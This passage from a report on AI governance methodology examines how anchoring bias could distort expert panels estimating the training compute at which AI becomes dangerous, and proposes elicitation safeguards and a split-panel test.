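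Most of these participants were not experts on what they were estimating, but anchoring also affects professionals. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges decided how much compensation to award in a serious injury case. Half of them first had to rule on whether the claim met the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. These judges awarded an average of $882,000, and the others awarded an average of $1,249,000. The minimum is irrelevant to what a serious injury is worth, but considering it seems to have lowered the awards by 29%.

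Whether expertise helps is less clear, since different studies have found experts anchoring less than novices, as much as them, and more. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two experiments, with 567 people in total, in which more extreme anchors had stronger effects and people trained in a visual estimation task anchored less than untrained people. Nobody can get that kind of training for danger-onset compute, because no one has ever estimated it and then learned the answer. Engineers who know a lot about training models may still be novices at estimating it.

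### Insufficient adjustment or selective recall

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start at the anchor, move towards a plausible answer and stop too early. According to a rival theory, selective accessibility, considering the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. An expert who has just considered whether danger begins near frontier scale might think mainly of the impressive things current models do, and so find a low threshold convincing.

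The theories suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too early, they may need more time, and if they recall one-sided facts, they need to look for facts on the other side. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the first theory in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that gave either half or twice the true length. High hints raised the average estimate by 1,567 km, but a two-minute limit for the whole list did not significantly strengthen the effect.

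One weakness of the test is that people with the time limit did not report feeling noticeably more pressure than the others. They spent about half as long on the list, but most answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions, so they may not have hurried. The other three studies found no effect of time either. Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the adjustment theory, and add that other experiments have already falsified selective accessibility. Organisers therefore can't derive a remedy from an agreed theory and have to rely on what has worked in experiments.

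The river study also shows how hard it is to separate bias from reasonable use of evidence. Participants received truthful hints about whether the river was longer or shorter than the number, so they should have given the hints some weight.

### When an answer near the frontier is correct

Frontier scale gives experts a similar hint if current models lack the dangerous capability. Suppose an expert who has not yet considered any existing model uses a normal curve for the exponent of danger-onset compute, with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1.5. She then learns for certain that runs of up to 10^26.7 FLOP, about the size of the largest known run, are too small. This rules out the lowest 42% of her curve. She spreads the whole of her probability over the remaining 58%, in proportion to what was there before:

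new F(x) = (old F(x) − 0.42) ÷ 0.58, for exponents x above 26.7

Her new median is where the old curve reaches 71% (0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58), about 10^27.8. Her new 10% quantile is where the old curve reaches 48%, about 10^26.9. The table also shows what she should believe if runs ten times as large also turn out to be too small.

| What she knows | 10% quantile (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about existing models | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
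| Runs up to 10^26.7 are too small | 8.3 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| Runs up to 10^27.7 are too small | 6.9 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^28 |

In the second row, her 10% quantile is only 1.7 times frontier scale. This follows from her original beliefs and one fact, so it need not be a sign of anchoring. It also isn't suspicious that her answers rise as models grow. Her median stays about one order of magnitude above the frontier in both cases, and a panel whose medians did the same year after year could be reasoning well.

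Real failures are weaker evidence than the example assumes, as the earlier case of a single failed run showed, so the correct shift is smaller. An expert who treats every failure as proof will raise her estimate too far, but she will have misweighed the evidence rather than anchored.

### When the capability already exists

If a model trained with 10^26.7 FLOP already has the capability, and its developers were not exceptionally lucky, frontier scale is an upper bound instead. The expert then keeps only the lowest 42% of her curve. Her median falls to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and her 10% quantile to 2.6 × 10^24, far below the compute used to train the models she works with every day.

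This may already be true of cyberattacks, since OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, though it has not published the model's training compute. For replacing an AI company's research staff, the frontier is more likely to be a lower bound.

An anchor at the frontier pulls estimates down in one case and up in the other. Suppose the pull moves each exponent a fifth of the way towards 26.7:

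| | Correct 10% quantile | Anchored 10% quantile | Correct median | Anchored median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current models lack the capability | 8.3 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 |
| A current model has it | 2.6 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^25 |

If a government accepts a 10% risk, the bias would make its limit only 10% too strict in the first case but almost three times too high in the second. Anchoring on the frontier therefore does the most harm once a dangerous model already exists, when experts need to consider how much smaller a dangerous model could have been.

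An expert's own best guess can also act as an anchor. To find a 10% quantile, people tend to start from their best guess and move down, but not far enough. Tversky and Kahneman report that in most studies about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. A 10% quantile too close to the median is too high, so this error makes a limit too permissive whether or not a current model has the capability. It partly offsets the error from anchoring on the size of current models if they all lack the capability, and adds to it if one of them has it.

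### Forecasts of training costs

No one appears to have run an experiment on anchoring in estimates of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of related quantities, in which people may have stayed too close to current values.

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar, comparing the forecasts with a model by Epoch AI, gives $60 million as both the experts' median and Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. By that estimate, spending had passed the superforecasters' figure a year before the deadline. It has since gone much higher. Cotra expected a dollar to buy about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025. By a rough calculation at that price, the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok-3, which came out in February 2025, would have cost about $120 million.

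One team wrote in its summary that its lower estimates "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier", while its higher ones started from company budgets or the cost of national projects such as the Apollo programme. Another team thought that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. The forecasts for later dates were also low. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year until 2050, compared with 34% to 91% in Epoch AI's model, which extrapolates past growth.

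This looks like insufficient adjustment, and one team used the word "anchor". But superforecasters normally start from the present and expect modest change, which has worked well on other subjects. They also had specific reasons, since technology companies were cutting costs in 2022 and some participants expected a shortage of training text to keep models small. Others may have overlooked that unreleased models counted. Careful but mistaken judgment would have led to the same answer as anchoring.

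The forecasts of algorithmic progress count against anchoring as a general explanation. The same superforecasters expected the compute needed for an image-recognition task to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra expected a halving every 2 to 3.5 years for transformative AI. Hadshar warns that the two forecasts are hard to compare, because progress on a narrow task is easier. Many participants extrapolated a growth rate for this question, whereas for costs many started from the latest figure. This difference suggests that an organiser can influence forecasts by presenting either a current level or a trend.

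Outdated information explains some of the errors on hardware. In one team, five of the eight people who forecast the price of computing relied on faulty data. According to the team's summary, many had used only an old Wikipedia article and so predicted prices that were worse than those already available. They may have adjusted sensibly from a wrong starting point. A good evidence dossier would have corrected the mistake but would not remove an anchoring bias.

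### Forecasts of time horizons

A more recent case is a set of forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In its LEAP survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents what the best horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months left in the year.

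The record cannot fall, so the forecasts can now only turn out about right or too low. The forecasters did expect growth, though. To get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. One new model covered most of that distance in less than three weeks, and a single jump like this can surprise forecasters who judged the average pace correctly.

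The experts' answer to another question fits anchoring better. They gave a 50% chance that a model would reach a horizon of 8 hours by 2030, but the pace implied by their own forecast for 2026 would put that in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters said 2028, close to the date their own pace implies, and the public said 2037. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may have adjusted too little from the current horizon. The experts' two forecasts are medians from separate questions, so they may also come from different people.

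Even if the XPT and LEAP forecasters did anchor, their forecasts don't show whether a panel would estimate danger-onset compute too high or too low. Someone who anchors on current capabilities will underestimate what a model with ten times the compute can do, and so give too high an estimate. Anchoring on current compute leads to too low an estimate, as long as no model has the dangerous capability yet.

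### Legal thresholds and numbers in the question

The judges who considered the $75,000 minimum anchored on a legal threshold that was irrelevant to the amount they had to decide. Experts on AI know several such thresholds. An American may think of the 10^26 FLOP in California's law, a European may think of the 10^25 in the AI Act, and a reader of draft treaties may think of 10^24. The first two are filters, so they are very weak evidence of where the danger begins.

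A threshold below an expert's honest estimate would pull her answer down and make the resulting limit too strict, while one above it would make the limit too permissive. Either way, the reasoning can become circular, because officials can cite a panel as independent support for 10^26 when that number has already pulled the panel's answers towards it.

The question itself can also supply an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for either the 10% or the 90% quantile of 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. They showed the group's median answers to a second group and asked for the odds that each answer exceeded the true value. If both groups had been free of bias, the second group would have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1.

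Neither group was well calibrated. Events to which the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, and events to which the second group gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time. If the same held for compute, a limit at the panel's 10% quantile would carry a 24% risk, while a panel that gave probabilities for fixed amounts of compute would overstate the risk in the low tail. Averaging 10% and 34% gives 22%, which is close to the observed 24% and 26%. This is another reason to ask every expert the question in both forms. But in surveys about the arrival of AI, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years tended to imply later dates, so the two errors may not always cancel.

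### What organisers can do

Organisers can hide some anchoring numbers from the experts. The Delphi briefing described earlier already omits the limits in draft treaties, and organisers can also leave out legal thresholds and avoid examples such as "for instance, 10^27" on the form. They can't hide the amount of compute used to train frontier models, which the experts already know and need as evidence.

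The IDEA protocol and SHELF ask for extreme values before a best guess, so an expert can't simply widen a range around her favourite number. This counters the anchor she produces herself, but is less certain to counter frontier scale, which she may adopt as her lowest plausible value without much thought. The facilitator can ask her to suppose that a team has succeeded with a hundredth of today's largest run and explain how, and then to explain how a run a thousand times as large could have failed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports smaller effects in studies that tried to counteract the bias, which supports such exercises in general but not these two in particular.

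Paying for accuracy is less promising. The meta-analysis found less anchoring where participants had an incentive, but *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same work, adds an experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives did not reduce it. Knowledge of the subject and attempts to counteract the bias did reduce anchoring in that experiment. Simply giving experts more time probably won't help, judging by the studies of Röseler and colleagues. In two of those studies, participants marked their answer on a visual scale or chose between two options, and the anchoring effect disappeared. Organisers could try letting experts mark their answer on a line from 10^22 to 10^40 FLOP, but the ends and the middle of the line might become anchors.

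Another precaution is to ask about capability before compute. Each expert first writes down what the best current models can do, what they lack, and whether any of them already has the dangerous capability. The last answer determines whether she should treat frontier scale as a lower or an upper bound. If she says a current model has the capability and then gives a median above frontier scale, the facilitator can ask her to reconsider. No one appears to have tested whether this order reduces anchoring. It makes current capabilities more prominent, so it could replace one anchor with another.

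Organisers can repeat the panel as models grow and compare the experts' later answers with their earlier ones. LEAP has shown that this is practical. After nine months, it asked again how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

Each time experts are asked about danger-onset compute, the question would assume algorithms from the same date. The expert who gave a median of 10^27.8 did so when the frontier was 10^26.7. If the frontier moves to 10^27.7 and no model has the capability, her own curve implies a new median of about 10^28.5. If she answers 10^29 instead, the organisers can ask why her answer is half an order of magnitude higher. She may have learned something about why the larger models fell short, or she may have anchored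 on the new frontier. They should collect her new answer before showing her the old one, so that the old one doesn't become an anchor too.

### A split-panel test

These precautions don't measure how strongly a particular kind of expert anchors. Organisers can measure that by giving different numbers to different people at random. This requires a panel far larger than sixteen, but LEAP has more than 300 experts, enough for three groups of 100.

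The first group answers the written-out question about replacing a research staff without seeing any number, and the organisers use its answers to choose the anchors. Suppose its members' best guesses have a median of 10^28 FLOP, and the exponents have a standard deviation of 1.5. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* recommends anchors one standard deviation on either side of the average, which gives 10^26.5 and 10^29.5. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, used the 15th and 85th percentiles of their first group's answers, which would give almost the same anchors here.

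The organisers then assign the other 200 experts to the two anchors by lottery and tell them so. Each expert says whether danger-onset compute is above or below the number on her form, and then gives a 10% quantile and a median. Suppose the middle answer for the median is 10^27.5 in the low-anchor group and 10^28.6 in the high-anchor group:

anchoring index = (28.6 − 27.5) ÷ (29.5 − 26.5) = 0.37

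If the answers in these groups vary as much as those in the first, the index has a 95% margin of sampling error of about ±0.17, so its true value is probably between 0.2 and 0.54. With eight experts in each group, the margin would be about ±0.6, which is too wide for the result to be useful.

The organisers should make the same comparison for the 10% quantiles. If the typical answers are 10^25.9 and 10^26.6, a number that the experts knew to be meaningless has changed the limit by a factor of five.

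They can also use the index to estimate how far frontier scale may have moved the first group. If a is the strength of the pull,

stated exponent = (1 − a) × exponent without the anchor + a × exponent of the anchor

With a stated exponent of 28, an anchor of 26.7 and a pull of 0.37, the exponent without the anchor would be (28 − 0.37 × 26.7) ÷ 0.63, or about 28.8. The corrected median is about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, six times the stated one. The organisers should publish the corrected median only as a check on the stated one. The size of frontier models may pull estimates more strongly than a lottery number does, since random anchors tend to have weaker effects. But experts who have worked with large models for years may already have allowed for this pull.

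An index near zero would show only that the experts can ignore an arbitrary number. All three groups know how large today's models are, and if that knowledge shifted their estimates equally, comparing the groups would not reveal it. The estimate for the treaty should come from the first group alone, because the organisers deliberately exposed the others to misleading numbers.
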